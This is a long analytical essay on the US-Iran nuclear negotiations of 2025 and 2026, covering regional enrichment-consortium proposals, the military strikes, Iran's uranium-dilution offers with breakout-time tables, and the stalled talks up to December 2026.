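When that article appeared on 13 May 2025, American and Iranian negotiators had been meeting for a month. Trump had written to Khamenei in March, setting a sixty-day deadline and warning of military consequences if Iran refused a deal. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, brought a document setting out Iran's ideas to the first round on 12 April, but Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said it was too soon and that he wanted to build rapport first, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published on 15 May. Witkoff took an updated version at the third round in late April. American experts sent back questions, and the Iranians replied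 with some of their own. At the fourth round, in Oman on 11 May, Witkoff handed over the first written American proposal.

### Who proposed the consortium

Four Iranian officials told Fassihi, a reporter for The New York Times, that Araghchi suggested a consortium to Witkoff at that meeting. Iran would enrich uranium to a low level and ship it to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for civilian use, and American companies might invest. According to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*, people from the partner countries, and possibly from the United States, would stay permanently at the Iranian sites.

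The arrangement would have no end date, whereas the JCPOA's limits on enrichment were to lapse after fifteen years. The Iranian officials thought this would let Trump argue that he had won more than Barack Obama. Mousavian made a similar argument in The New York Times' *Iran Proposes Novel Path to Nuclear Deal With U.S.* (2025) and said a regional deal would also restrain the enrichment ambitions of Iran's neighbours.

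An unnamed American official gave a different account in Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025): Oman had raised the idea and the United States had adopted it. Araghchi himself credited the Omani mediators with proposals that removed obstacles. Sinaiee's *Island vibes?* (2025) reported that Esmail Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, said Tehran would welcome a consortium "if it were proposed", which suggests that the offer had not come from his own government.

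The accounts are easier to reconcile if they describe two different schemes. Iran's would have brought foreigners into Iranian plants that kept enriching uranium, while the one Washington adopted would eventually have replaced those plants. Oman may have turned the first into the second, though that is a guess. The evidence that Iran floated its own version is fairly good. It comes from four officials and several Iranian newspapers, and Araghchi had visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE just before the fourth round of talks. Iranian officials also had reason to say little about it in public, as *Farhikhtegan*, a newspaper affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, asked on its front page whether the plan was "a service or treason".

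### The American paper of 31 May

On 31 May Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, delivered a new American paper to Iran. Neither government released the text, so reporters had to piece it together from officials' descriptions. The fullest list of terms is in Axios' *Scoop* (2025) of 2 June, which relied on two people with direct knowledge of the paper. It called its contents "preliminary ideas" for the next round. In the first stage, Iran would:

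- enrich to no more than 3%, for a period still to be negotiated;
- leave its underground enrichment plants idle, also for a negotiated period, and limit the plants above ground to what reactor fuel required;
- build no new enrichment plants and stop research on new centrifuges;
- dismantle critical equipment for converting and processing uranium;
- apply the Additional Protocol on inspections at once.

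Washington would relax sanctions only after Iran had shown "real commitment", as judged by the United States and the IAEA.

Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025) reported in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* that, under the proposal, the United States would help Iran obtain power reactors and would negotiate the construction of enrichment plants under a consortium of regional countries. Iran would then have to stop all enrichment on its own soil. The consortium would supply fuel to Iran and to any neighbour that wanted it.

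For a few days, some news outlets reported that the paper allowed enrichment in Iran, while others reported that it forbade it. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of an American institute that favours military restraint, worked out that the first group was describing the interim stage and the second the final one. Trump added to the confusion on 2 June, hours after Axios published the terms, by writing that the United States would "not allow any enrichment of uranium". He may have meant the final stage.

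The reports also differ on when Iran would have had to stop enriching uranium. According to Fassihi and colleagues, it would have had to stop once it received any benefit from the American promises. Responsible Statecraft and Ynetnews' *Uranium enrichment allowed under nuclear deal US has offered to Iran* tie the halt to the completion of the regional plant. Under the first reading, Iran might have had to shut down its centrifuges in return for an early reactor contract, years before it could get fuel from elsewhere. Under the second, Iran would have kept enriching through every delay in building the plant, and the United States and Israel would have borne the risk that the plant never opened. Since such a plant would take years to build, Trump's successor might well have had to enforce the last stage.

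Idling the underground plants, which held most of Iran's centrifuges, would have cut its capacity sharply and moved what remained to buildings that an ordinary air raid could destroy. Israel would have had less to fear from such a programme, but Iran would have had to accept this vulnerability and then wait for the Americans to judge its behaviour before getting sanctions relief. None of the published summaries gives a permitted number of centrifuges, on which the JCPOA's one-year breakout time had largely depended.

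### Where the plant would stand

The paper left the site of the regional plant open, although American officials had said it could not be in Iran. A senior Iranian official said in Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* that a consortium inside Iran might "warrant consideration", but that one based abroad was "certainly doomed to fail".

Axios described a way both governments might claim success. If a group of states gradually took over supervision of enrichment in Iran, Washington could say that Iran was no longer enriching by itself, and Tehran could say that enrichment on its territory continued. This required Washington to object only to Iranian control of enrichment, but Trump's post of 2 June ruled out enrichment by anyone.

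Omani and Saudi officials discussed another possibility, an enrichment plant on an island in the Persian Gulf. Von Hippel had suggested this about ten years earlier. It would let Iranians say that they were still enriching while Americans said that it was not happening on Iranian soil. Two Iranian officials told Fassihi and colleagues that their negotiators planned to ask for one of Iran's own islands, perhaps Kish or Qeshm. The newspaper *Israel Hayom* cited an Arab source who suggested Greater Tunb, Lesser Tunb or Abu Musa, which Iran controls and the UAE claims. Iranian critics protested on social media that putting the plant there would undermine Iran's claim to the islands.

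Von Hippel, Mousavian and their colleagues at Princeton preferred to put the plant in a partner country. Iran would make the centrifuges and ship them there, and Iranian technicians would run them. The *Bulletin* published the details on 2 June, and Kobayashi (2026) quotes them at length in *The Iranian Nuclear Development Issue*. Oman would host the plant, and the UAE would host the headquarters. Saudi Arabia would import or mine the uranium, turn it into gas, store the enriched product and convert it to oxide for fuel, and would probably provide most of the money. The consortium would choose the centrifuge model, and Iran would have no say in the choice.

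The sites differ in who would control the ground around the centrifuges:

| Site | Is it Iranian soil? | Whose forces would control it | Who put it forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Iran | Yes | Iran's | Iran |
| Kish or Qeshm | Yes | Iran's | Iranian officials, as a bargaining position |
| The Tunbs or Abu Musa | Iran and the UAE disagree | Iran's | An unnamed Arab source |
| Oman | No | Oman's | The Princeton group |

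A plant on an island would have been easier to monitor and to bomb than one under a mountain, but the location would have done little to stop Iran from seizing it if Iranian forces held the island. That risk would have grown with the number of customers, because a larger plant could produce weapon-grade uranium faster. One large reactor needs 100,000 SWU a year, so a plant that fuelled Bushehr and the four reactors at Barakah in the UAE would need a capacity of about 500,000 SWU a year. Once its cascades were rearranged, such a plant could turn reactor-grade uranium into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in about a day.

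The Omani plan deals with this much better. Iran would have had to invade Oman to seize the machines, and Oman could not easily have maintained them without Iranian help. The plan would also have kept Iranian scientists employed. One Iranian official told Fassihi and colleagues that the government feared losing its best nuclear specialists if they had no work while others built the consortium.

The plan's weakness was that Iran would have kept its centrifuge factories, its research and a number of pilot cascades on its side of the Gulf. A single cascade of advanced machines could have turned its 60% uranium into weapon-grade material within months. The plan therefore depended on a separate provision to dilute the highly enriched uranium to below 5%, under IAEA supervision, and burn it in Iran's power reactor. Von Hippel and Mousavian (2026), in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation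 regime*, acknowledge that Iran was willing to accept multinational control but would not move its enrichment to a neutral country, as they had recommended.

### A face-saving step

Nephew and Clawson published their critique on 5 June, while Tehran was still preparing its reply. They warned that Iran could seize any plant on its soil, which also applied to Iranian commentators' suggestion that Natanz or Fordow become an international plant. They wanted Washington to judge the stockpile, the inspections and the centrifuges as though the consortium did not exist.

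They also saw ways a consortium could do harm. Foreign engineers might help Iran master steps it had not perfected, so Nephew and Clawson wanted to forbid any transfer of advanced centrifuges or technical support. Governments might use the partners' presence as an excuse for weaker IAEA inspection. American staff might become hostages if Iran decided to build a bomb. The region also did not need a consortium's fuel, because its nuclear programmes were either too young to need more or already had suppliers.

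Kobayashi, a researcher at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, develops the last point by comparing the Gulf with Europe in the 1970s. Urenco's founders had enough demand to support a plant, and they all wanted to depend less on the United States. Von Hippel and Mousavian do not dispute the economics. They argue only that a state that insists on its own plant should share control of it.

Defenders of the consortium answered that Nephew and Clawson were comparing it with the wrong alternative. Soon after the June strikes, Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued that Iran had refused zero enrichment for two decades, and that the refusal had led first to an impasse and then to war. If the realistic alternative was a purely Iranian programme, engineers from Saudi Arabia and the UAE would add information that inspectors might lack. Von Hippel thought those two governments would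 watch Iran closely for reasons of their own. A share in the plant might also persuade Saudi Arabia to give up its plan to enrich uranium by itself.

Much of the benefit that Mousavian claimed for the plan would have come from a smaller uranium stockpile and fewer centrifuges, which any agreement could provide, so Nephew and Clawson are more persuasive on breakout. Unlike the JCPOA, a consortium might make Iran's limits permanent, at least on paper, and give a stake in the result to Arab governments that had felt excluded in 2015. Neither change would stop a government that had decided to build a bomb, but both could affect whether an agreement survives until such a decision.

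Nephew and Clawson called consortium schemes "face-saving steps rather than cure-alls". Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who favoured trying the idea, also said its purpose was to let both sides save face. He thought the talks needed this because each government had publicly demanded something the other had publicly refused.

### The leaders, Israel and the Gulf states

Khamenei allowed his negotiators to discuss almost anything except the full dismantling of the nuclear programme. He had told earlier negotiators that if Iran were to give up enrichment, it would have to happen after his death or he would have to resign. On 14 May, one of his senior advisers told NBC News that if the United States lifted all sanctions, Iran would enrich only to civilian levels, give up its highly enriched uranium and let inspectors verify this.

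Trump's position shifted. He told reporters on 15 May that a deal was close. Late in May he said he wanted an agreement under which "we can blow up whatever we want", which senior Iranian officials called a fantasy. He also said repeatedly that he wanted to avoid war. Dozens of Republican senators urged him to insist on zero enrichment and complete dismantlement, but the terms Witkoff offered on 31 May fell short of both. Telling its supporters something different from what it offered Iran may have been sensible bargaining by the administration, but it gave Tehran good reason to wonder which position would survive a vote in Washington. The Princeton group wanted a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate, because Trump had been able to leave the JCPOA on his own.

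Netanyahu lobbied for the most restrictive deal possible and argued for military action. According to Axios, he was preparing to strike quickly if the talks failed, and American officials worried that he might do so without Trump's approval. Trump warned him against anything that would harm the negotiations. Israeli officials thought it was a good time to strike, because Iran's air defences were in poor condition and its allies Hamas and Hezbollah were weak. An interim stage in which Iran kept enriching for years would have let that opportunity pass. Ynetnews' *Washington's quiet pivot on Iran could reshape nuclear talks* reported that the paper of 31 May had alarmed Israel.

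The Gulf states would have had to pay for the plant, and possibly host it, but they said little in public. Saudi Arabia supported the American talks with Iran. It was also seeking its own nuclear programme with American help and, according to Responsible Statecraft, had seen little reason to join a venture in which Iran had the advantage. Under the Omani plan, Saudi Arabia would have been the main funder of a plant in another country that used Iranian centrifuges, and would have had no centrifuges of its own.

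### From Khamenei's speech to the Israeli attack

On 4 June Khamenei attacked the American proposal in a speech at the tomb of Ayatollah Khomeini. He said giving up enrichment was "100%" against Khomeini's slogan "We can", according to the BBC's *Iran's supreme leader criticises US proposal for nuclear agreement*. He argued that a hundred power stations would be useless to Iran without enrichment, because it would have to beg the United States for fuel. PBS's *Iran's supreme leader criticizes U.S. proposal in nuclear talks* points out that he neither rejected the talks nor insisted on any particular level of enrichment. Trump complained the same day that Iran was "slow-walking" its decision.

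Baghaei gave Iran's formal answer on 9 June. He called the American offer unacceptable, said it did not reflect the previous rounds of talks, and promised that Iran would send a "reasonable, logical" proposal through Oman, according to Reuters (2025). An Iranian diplomat quoted in Reuters' *Iran to present counter-proposal to U.S. in nuclear talks* (2025) said the offer had not resolved the differences over enrichment on Iranian soil or over sending all of Iran's highly enriched uranium abroad. Baghaei had already objected that the offer gave no sufficient assurance about when and how the United States would lift sanctions.

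Trump's sixty-day deadline, counted from the first meeting, ran out on 11 June. The United States began moving staff out of embassies in Iraq and other Arab countries that day. On 12 June the IAEA's board censured Iran after a report that Iran had not cooperated properly with investigations into nuclear material at undeclared sites, according to *Iran Announces a New Nuclear Enrichment Site after UN Watchdog Censure* (Liechtenstein, Gambrell and Madhani, 2025). Iran responded by announcing its third enrichment plant.

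Israel attacked early the next morning. The Arms Control Association notes that Araghchi and Witkoff had been due to meet in Oman on 15 June for the sixth round of talks. Iran withdrew, and on 21 June, Washington time, American bombers joined the attack.

Baghaei's rejection did not end the negotiations, since he announced a counter-offer in the same statement and the next meeting remained scheduled. Netanyahu had reportedly been preparing for the talks to collapse, but Israel attacked before they had done so. He may have feared that the sixth round would fail and give Iran more time, or that it would succeed on terms like those in the 31 May paper. Israel's objections to that paper make the second motive plausible but do not prove it.

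### How close the two sides were

Some common ground is well documented. Iran was prepared to cap enrichment at reactor grade and to accept inspections and foreign staff. The United States had offered in writing to temporarily tolerate low-level enrichment in Iran. Both countries had accepted a regional consortium as a basis for discussion. Axios and The New York Times each had several sources for the main terms.

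The two sides clearly had not agreed on the central question. Washington wanted Iranian enrichment to end when the consortium took over, while Iran wanted a consortium that would let it keep enriching. On 2 June Araghchi said there would be no agreement unless the United States respected Iran's right to enrich. They also disagreed about the order of steps. Iranian officials said they would not dilute or export their enriched uranium unless sanctions relief came at the same time, whereas the American paper put Iranian compliance first.

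How far either side would have moved is guesswork. Iranian officials told reporters anonymously that they wanted to keep the talks alive and were open to an island site, but officials who speak anonymously during negotiations are often using the press to bargain. Trump's optimism in May and Araghchi's confidence in June that a breakthrough would come are weak evidence for the same reason. Nobody outside the Iranian government could say what the promised counter-proposal would contain. There is also no sign that Saudi Arabia or the UAE had agreed to buy shares or send engineers.

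A working consortium was therefore a long way off in June 2025. It had no site or agreed members, and the two main parties wanted it for opposite purposes. They seem to have been much closer to an interim agreement that would cap enrichment, bring the inspectors back and postpone the argument over the final stage. Such a deal might have removed the uranium enriched to 60%, which was the most urgent danger. But Israel would have seen it as leaving Iran's capability in place and relying on a promise about a plant that did not exist.

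### Iranian proposals after the strikes

Iran remained interested in a consortium after the strikes. President Masoud Pezeshkian soon called the Saudi crown prince and the president of the UAE and said that Iran was ready to negotiate again and would welcome help from "friendly and brotherly nations". He still wanted an agreement that respected Iran's "rightful entitlements", which appeared to include enrichment. According to Responsible Statecraft, Saudi Arabia might now be more willing to join, because Iran had fired at American bases on the Arab side of the Gulf and another war could draw the kingdom in.

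Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Abbas Milani, a historian of Iran, drew the opposite lesson from the war. In *Time for Iran to make a no-enrichment nuclear deal* (2025), they urged Tehran to give up enrichment. They argued that Iran needed to enrich only if it wanted to keep open a route to bomb material, and that ordinary Iranians would gain from closing that route.

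Mohammad Javad Zarif, who in 2005 had argued against relying on foreign fuel and later negotiated the JCPOA as foreign minister, made the most developed Iranian proposal. In 2025, after leaving office, he and a colleague proposed a Middle East Network for Atomic Research and Advancement (MENARA) in a Guardian article. Zarif presented it again on 3 November in a speech in Hiroshima to the Pugwash Conferences, a long-running forum where scientists discuss nuclear weapons. Kobayashi reproduces the passage on MENARA.

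The network would include an enrichment consortium that pooled the members' "existing capabilities". Members would inspect one another and also accept IAEA safeguards. Any Middle Eastern state could join if it renounced nuclear weapons and met strict inspection rules, which would exclude Israel unless it gave up its arsenal. Zarif insisted that Iran would keep its right to peaceful enrichment under the NPT.

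Mutual inspection would go further than the Iranian offer of May, in which visits seem to have gone only one way. It would let Iran and Saudi Arabia see each other's programmes, and make the scheme easier to defend in Iran as a bargain between equals. But Zarif did not name the members or say which country would do which part of the work. The question that had stopped the talks in June, whether centrifuges would keep running in Iran, was still open.

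Zarif also could not commit his government. Kobayashi believes that reformist politicians and officials in Tehran took the idea seriously, but hardliners dominated the parliament and had become more determined to keep a national programme. By the end of 2025 the region's governments had not begun substantive talks on the idea. UN sanctions were back and Iran was keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites, so a Saudi or Emirati partner would have had to invest in a programme whose surviving machines and uranium nobody outside Iran could count.

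## Enrichment terms in the talks and war of 2026

The June 2025 strikes changed what Washington and Tehran were negotiating over. In the spring of 2025 they had argued mainly about Iran's operating centrifuges. By early 2026 Iran's large plants were damaged or idle, and the more urgent question was what had happened to the uranium it had already enriched. Iranian officials again offered to join a regional consortium, though Iran now had much less to contribute.

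### What the June 2025 strikes left

The bombing severely damaged Iran's main enrichment plants. Kimball (2026), in *Trump’s Chaotic and Reckless Iran Nuclear Policy*, estimated that Iran would need years to rebuild them fully, but only months to enrich small amounts of uranium to bomb grade and turn them into metal. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which opposed the strikes, but he concedes a point to those who favoured them by estimating that full rebuilding would take years.

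His second estimate depends on the 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which the strikes did not remove. Most of it probably lies underground at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Inspectors could not check because Iran kept them out of every bombed site. Kimball says this violates Iran's safeguards obligations.

The results were mixed for a government worried about an Iranian bomb. Iran could no longer enrich on a large scale, but it needed only a small hidden cascade to enrich its 60% uranium to weapons grade. Inspectors had known how much of that uranium there was before June 2025, but they no longer did.

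### Iran's offers in February 2026

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters, and Trump sent a large naval force to the region. Indirect talks opened in Oman on 6 February. The United States wanted Iran to give up enrichment permanently, dismantle its nuclear programme and accept limits on its missiles. Kyiv Post noted that the United States had also demanded that Iran surrender its highly enriched uranium.

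Iran's replies became public piecemeal, mostly through anonymous officials. On 2 February, one of them told Reuters that Iran could hand over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium and accept "zero enrichment under a consortium arrangement", according to Iran International's *Iran, US officials may meet in Turkey in coming days* (2026). The same day, Ali Bagheri, an official at Iran's Supreme National Security Council, denied that Iran planned to send uranium to any country. His denial, quoted in Iran International's *Iran official says no plan to transfer enriched uranium abroad* (2026), did not mention the consortium.

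A week later the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Iran could dilute its most highly enriched uranium in exchange for the lifting of all financial sanctions, according to Dawn's *Iran says it could dilute enriched uranium if all sanctions are lifted* (2026). According to Litnarovych (2026), a writer for a Ukrainian news site, the Wall Street Journal then reported that Iranian negotiators in Oman had gone further by suggesting sending the uranium abroad, perhaps to Russia, and pausing enrichment for several years. Another summary of the same report, torre.news' *Iran considering sending enriched uranium to Russia* (2026), puts the pause at up to three years.

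Iran made its last offer before the final round on 22 February. According to ThePrint, a senior official told Reuters that Iran would seriously consider sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad, diluting the rest and helping create a regional enrichment consortium. In return, Iran wanted sanctions relief and recognition of its right to enrich. It was also willing to let American companies work as contractors in its oil and gas industry, according to Kyiv Post. But Firstpost's *Iran refuses to export highly enriched uranium* (2026), published the same day, reported that Iran would export none of the uranium and would instead dilute it to 20% or below under IAEA supervision.

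| Date | The uranium already enriched | Future enrichment in Iran | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Hand over 400 kg | None, "under a consortium arrangement" | Yes, without details |
| 9 February | Dilute it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 17 February | Send some or all abroad | Pause of up to three years | Regional, to make fuel plates |
| 22 February, first report | Half abroad, dilute the rest | Recognition of the right to enrich | Regional, to enrich |
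| 22 February, second report | Keep it all, dilute to 20% or below | Iran insists on the right | Not mentioned |

Some of these differences may reflect movement in the talks, and others may reflect disagreements within Tehran, where officials who want a deal and officials who oppose one both talk to reporters. The accounts agree most closely that Iran would make its 60% uranium less dangerous in some way and would not permanently renounce enrichment. Ali Larijani, who had negotiated over the Russian offer in 2006 and was by then Iran's security chief, made the second point publicly. He told Al Jazeera on 15 February that the IAEA could monitor every Iranian facility, but that a country that had mastered enrichment could not realistically be expected to abandon it, according to DW.

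### Which consortium Iran had in mind

Reuters and The Wall Street Journal separately reported Iranian interest in a regional consortium, so Iran almost certainly raised the idea again. It is much less clear what the consortium would have done.

The wording of 2 February is closest to the American paper of May 2025. If Iran accepted both zero enrichment and a consortium, the consortium would presumably enrich uranium outside Iran and sell it the fuel. But the official may have meant only that Iran would stop enriching alone, while a jointly owned plant operated on its territory. The two sides had explored the same ambiguity in 2025.

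A consortium that made fuel plates would have served research reactors, such as the small one in Tehran that makes medical isotopes, rather than power reactors such as Bushehr, which use fuel rods. It would not have needed centrifuges at first, because it could have used uranium that Iran had already enriched. Washington would have found it easier to accept than a joint enrichment plant, but Iran, which has made its own plates for the Tehran reactor, would have gained much less from it.

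By 22 February Iran was again proposing a consortium for enrichment, along with a demand that the United States recognise its right to enrich. This was close to Iran's position of May 2025. None of the reports names a partner, a site or a limit on capacity. Nor do they describe any American reply, and the White House did not immediately comment. There is no sign that the two governments negotiated over the consortium's terms.

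### How much time dilution would buy

Most of the February offers included diluting enriched uranium. How useful that would be depends heavily on the final enrichment level, which the reports either omit or put as high as 20%.

Suppose Iran mixed its 440.9 kg of 60% uranium with M kilograms of natural uranium to reach an enrichment level x. The uranium-235 in the mixture must equal the amount in the two ingredients:

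0.60 × 440.9 + 0.00711 × M = x × (440.9 + M)

Diluting the stockpile to 20% would take about 914 kg of natural uranium and leave Iran with 1,355 kg of 20% uranium. Diluting it to 3.67%, the JCPOA limit, would take almost 8,400 kg and leave more than 8,800 kg. The next table shows how much enrichment work it would take to make 25 kg of 90% uranium, enough for one bomb, from each level, and how long a hidden cascade of 164 IR-6 centrifuges would need at the capacity Iran claims.

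| Enrichment level of the stock | Size of the stock | Feed for one bomb | Uranium-235 left in waste | Separative work | Time in one cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, undiluted | 441 kg | 44 kg | 20% | 56 SWU | 12 days |
| 20% | 1,355 kg | 131 kg | 3.5% | 260 SWU | 2 months |
| 3.67% | 8,830 kg | 752 kg | 0.7% | 1,320 SWU | 10 months |

Diluted to either 20% or reactor grade, the stock would still contain enough uranium for at least ten bombs. Dilution undoes separative work but removes no uranium-235, so a state with centrifuges can enrich the material again. Diluting to 20% would add several weeks to the time a small secret plant needs to enrich uranium for each bomb, and diluting to reactor grade would add most of a year.

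Iran could also use the diluted uranium as reactor fuel. The stock would be more than forty times what the JCPOA let Iran keep, but only enough to fuel Bushehr for about four months. If a consortium or a Russian company made it into fuel rods, Iran could use up the stock by burning them. Washington preferred exporting the uranium to this plan because it would be quicker and safer.

Every version also required a reliable count of Iran's uranium, because sending half of it abroad means little if the total is unknown. Firstpost, for example, puts the stock at 300 kg. That figure may be a mistake, but if Iran declared 300 kg and had 440.9 kg, the undeclared 140.9 kg would be enough for three bombs.

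### Oman's account and Witkoff's

The third round took place on 26 February. Kimball wrote that day that Iran had reportedly made an offer closer to what he recommended, which was for Iran to let inspectors return and voluntarily suspend enrichment for several years. On 27 February the mediator, Omani foreign minister Badr Albusaidi, announced a breakthrough and said peace was within reach. He said Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium, to accept full IAEA verification and to downgrade its existing stock irreversibly to "the lowest level possible".

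Zero stockpile does not require zero enrichment. A plant can enrich uranium continuously without building up a stockpile if it turns its product into fuel immediately, and its owner can still change what it produces. The pledge would nonetheless have been valuable, because a hidden cascade would have had to start from natural uranium. Combined with a suspension of several years, it would have gone well beyond the JCPOA, at least while the suspension lasted.

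Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, described the talks very differently. He said that the Iranians began by insisting on an "inalienable right" to enrich, rejected an American proposal for zero enrichment and boasted that their 460 kg of 60% uranium could make eleven bombs. Diplomats who knew about the talks replied that he had misrepresented this exchange and that the American negotiators had misunderstood Iran's proposal, including its offer to suspend enrichment and its reasons for distrusting an American offer to supply fuel.

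These accounts overlap more than they seem to. Iran had claimed the right to enrich in every negotiation since 2003, including those in which it agreed to suspend enrichment. A negotiator could insist on the right and, later in the same meeting, offer not to use it. The figure of eleven bombs is simple arithmetic, and an Iranian might have quoted it to show how much his government was prepared to give up. Whether he meant it as a threat depends on the tone and context, and the only evidence of those is the conflicting recollections of people with a stake in the matter.

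Iran's distrust of the fuel offer was unsurprising, since the United States had cut off fuel for the Tehran research reactor after the 1979 revolution. A consortium could have offered a fuel guarantee from several governments, which Iran might have found easier to accept than one from Washington.

Albusaidi and Witkoff both had reasons to slant their accounts. Albusaidi was trying to prevent a war and may have described terms as agreed when Iran had only indicated it might accept them. Witkoff had to explain why the talks had failed. Kimball's report of a late Iranian offer gives some support to Albusaidi's account, although it was second-hand.

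A misunderstanding may have made war easier to choose, but it was probably not the main cause. Even by Albusaidi's account, Iran had not agreed to Trump's demand that it give up enrichment permanently.

### The attack of 28 February

On 20 February Trump gave Iran ten days to reach a deal. The negotiators expected to meet again on 2 March, when the deadline ran out. Israel and the United States attacked two days before that, on 28 February. Israel's June 2025 attack had also come two days before a scheduled meeting.

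The decision seems to have depended on more than the nuclear terms. On 11 February Netanyahu urged Trump to join a war, which Netanyahu expected to bring down the Iranian government. On 26 February, while his envoys were still negotiating, Trump reportedly approved a plan to kill Iran's leaders. Kimball noted that week that Israel was threatening to strike Iran's missile sites even if Washington and Tehran reached a nuclear agreement. No enrichment arrangement would have met Israel's objection to the missiles.

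Keeping Iran from using the uranium was still one of the Israeli and American aims in the war, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026). In November, after the bombing, inspectors still had not verified how much of the uranium had survived or where it was, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). The war killed Khamenei and Larijani, so different people were in charge in Tehran when the next negotiations began.

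### The memorandum of 17 June

A ceasefire took hold in April, and negotiators met in Islamabad. By June Washington had softened its position on Iran's enriched uranium. Sputnik's *Trump Agrees to In-Country Dilution of Iran’s Enriched Uranium* (2026), citing Axios, reported that Trump accepted diluting it inside Iran under UN inspectors as one possible solution. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the reported concession is consistent with what followed.

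On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. It required, at a minimum, down-blending the highly enriched uranium on site. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that the two governments then had sixty days to reach a final agreement on the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions. The future of enrichment was among the questions still to be settled in that period.

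This order was sensible because it dealt first with the material that could be made into a bomb soonest and put off the question that had deadlocked the two sides since 2005. Iran had no large plant in operation, so postponing that question was less dangerous than it would have been a year earlier. The risk was in the uranium, because diluting it on site required Iran to let inspectors into places it had barred them from for a year.

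Officials held technical talks in Switzerland on 21 and 28 June. On 8 July the ceasefire broke down after Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil supply. The sixty days ended on 17 August without a deal. The truce had ended over control of the strait, so neither government had tested the other on the nuclear terms.

### From the September offer to December

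Later offers dealt mostly with the order of concessions. American and Iranian officials talked at the UN General Assembly in September, and an offer that month to move the enriched uranium to a third party did not lead to an agreement. Qatar, which was mediating alongside Pakistan, gave Iran a draft peace plan on 25 October. A senior Iranian official called it unacceptable, according to Reuters' *Qatari mediators return to Tehran to push for US-Iran deal, official says* (2026). Washington wanted nuclear issues in the talks from the start, while Tehran wanted the United States first to end its blockade of Iranian ports and lift sanctions on oil exports.

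The failure of the June memorandum had hardened the American position, and Al-Monitor reported that the administration now wanted nuclear concessions at the start instead of later. The failure led Iran, by contrast, to set seven demands that Washington had to meet before any nuclear talks, including sanctions relief and the release of billions of dollars in frozen assets.

There was a brief opening early in November, when officials told The New York Times, without giving details, that Iran was reviewing "concrete proposals" from the mediators on the future of its programme, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reviews mediators' proposals on nuclear program's future*. Associated Press' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026) confirmed that the proposals came from Qatar. Iran also sent Washington its own proposal, but an Iranian official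 said in Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) that Tehran would discuss it only after the United States had met the seven demands.

Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed a report by the Saudi-owned broadcaster Al Arabiya that Qatar and Pakistan had suggested capping enrichment in Iran at 3.67%, and that a preliminary agreement might be near. The cap would have restored the JCPOA's limit and left the programme in Iranian hands, but no agreement followed.

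Iran's position on the uranium had become stricter since February. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council since August, said on 11 November that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material and that he had told Moscow so, RFE/RL reported. Nine days later, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called keeping the uranium in Iran a red line but said "a fair solution" was possible. Trump replied that the Iranians did not want a deal acceptable to him, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026).

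Araghchi's second condition was that any arrangement for the uranium should follow Iran's needs, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). A strict reading would allow very little, since Russia already fuels Bushehr. But Iran could point to the Tehran research reactor, which uses 20% uranium, and ask to keep the whole stock at that level. A hidden cascade could then produce enough uranium for a bomb in about two months.

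On 1 December Trump said the United States was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" and wanted a long-term end to the war, according to Reuters' *Trump says US is not looking for an agreement with Iran* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) reported that Netanyahu was again pressing him for military action. Qatar said the same day that it was still trying to revive the talks, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). On 6 December Araghchi said Iran was ready to negotiate if it saw sincere intentions. He also seemed to loosen the seven demands slightly, saying the United States could either meet them or take confidence-building steps that would let the two sides begin technical discussions about them.

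Nobody has reported a shared-enrichment scheme among the terms exchanged since the June memorandum. The known offers concern where the existing uranium should go, what enrichment level Iran may reach and who should make the first concession. This is only weak evidence that the two governments have abandoned the idea, because neither has disclosed the November proposals. At most, the mediators could bring it back if talks ever return to the future of enrichment, using Zarif's plan for a regional network or the Princeton group's plan for a plant in Oman.

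### The case for zero enrichment

After the 2025 strikes, Hecker and Milani urged Tehran to give up enrichment, arguing that it served only to keep open a route to bomb material. The economics support their argument. Iran has one large power reactor, and Russia supplies its fuel. South Korea runs a large fleet of reactors without enriching any uranium, and the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment before it built its first reactor.

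The war strengthened their argument. For years Iran had stayed close to being able to build a bomb without building one, possibly to deter attack. PISM judged that the war seemed to show that this policy was foolish. Iran's capability had alarmed its enemies into attacking instead of deterring them.

Zero enrichment would also be simpler to enforce than a limit. Inspectors would not have to count centrifuges or measure enrichment levels, because any working centrifuge would be a violation. Iran would also be giving up less than in 2015, when it would have had to shut down thousands of working centrifuges. By 2026 the United States and Israel had already wrecked most of its enrichment capacity.

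### The case against demanding it

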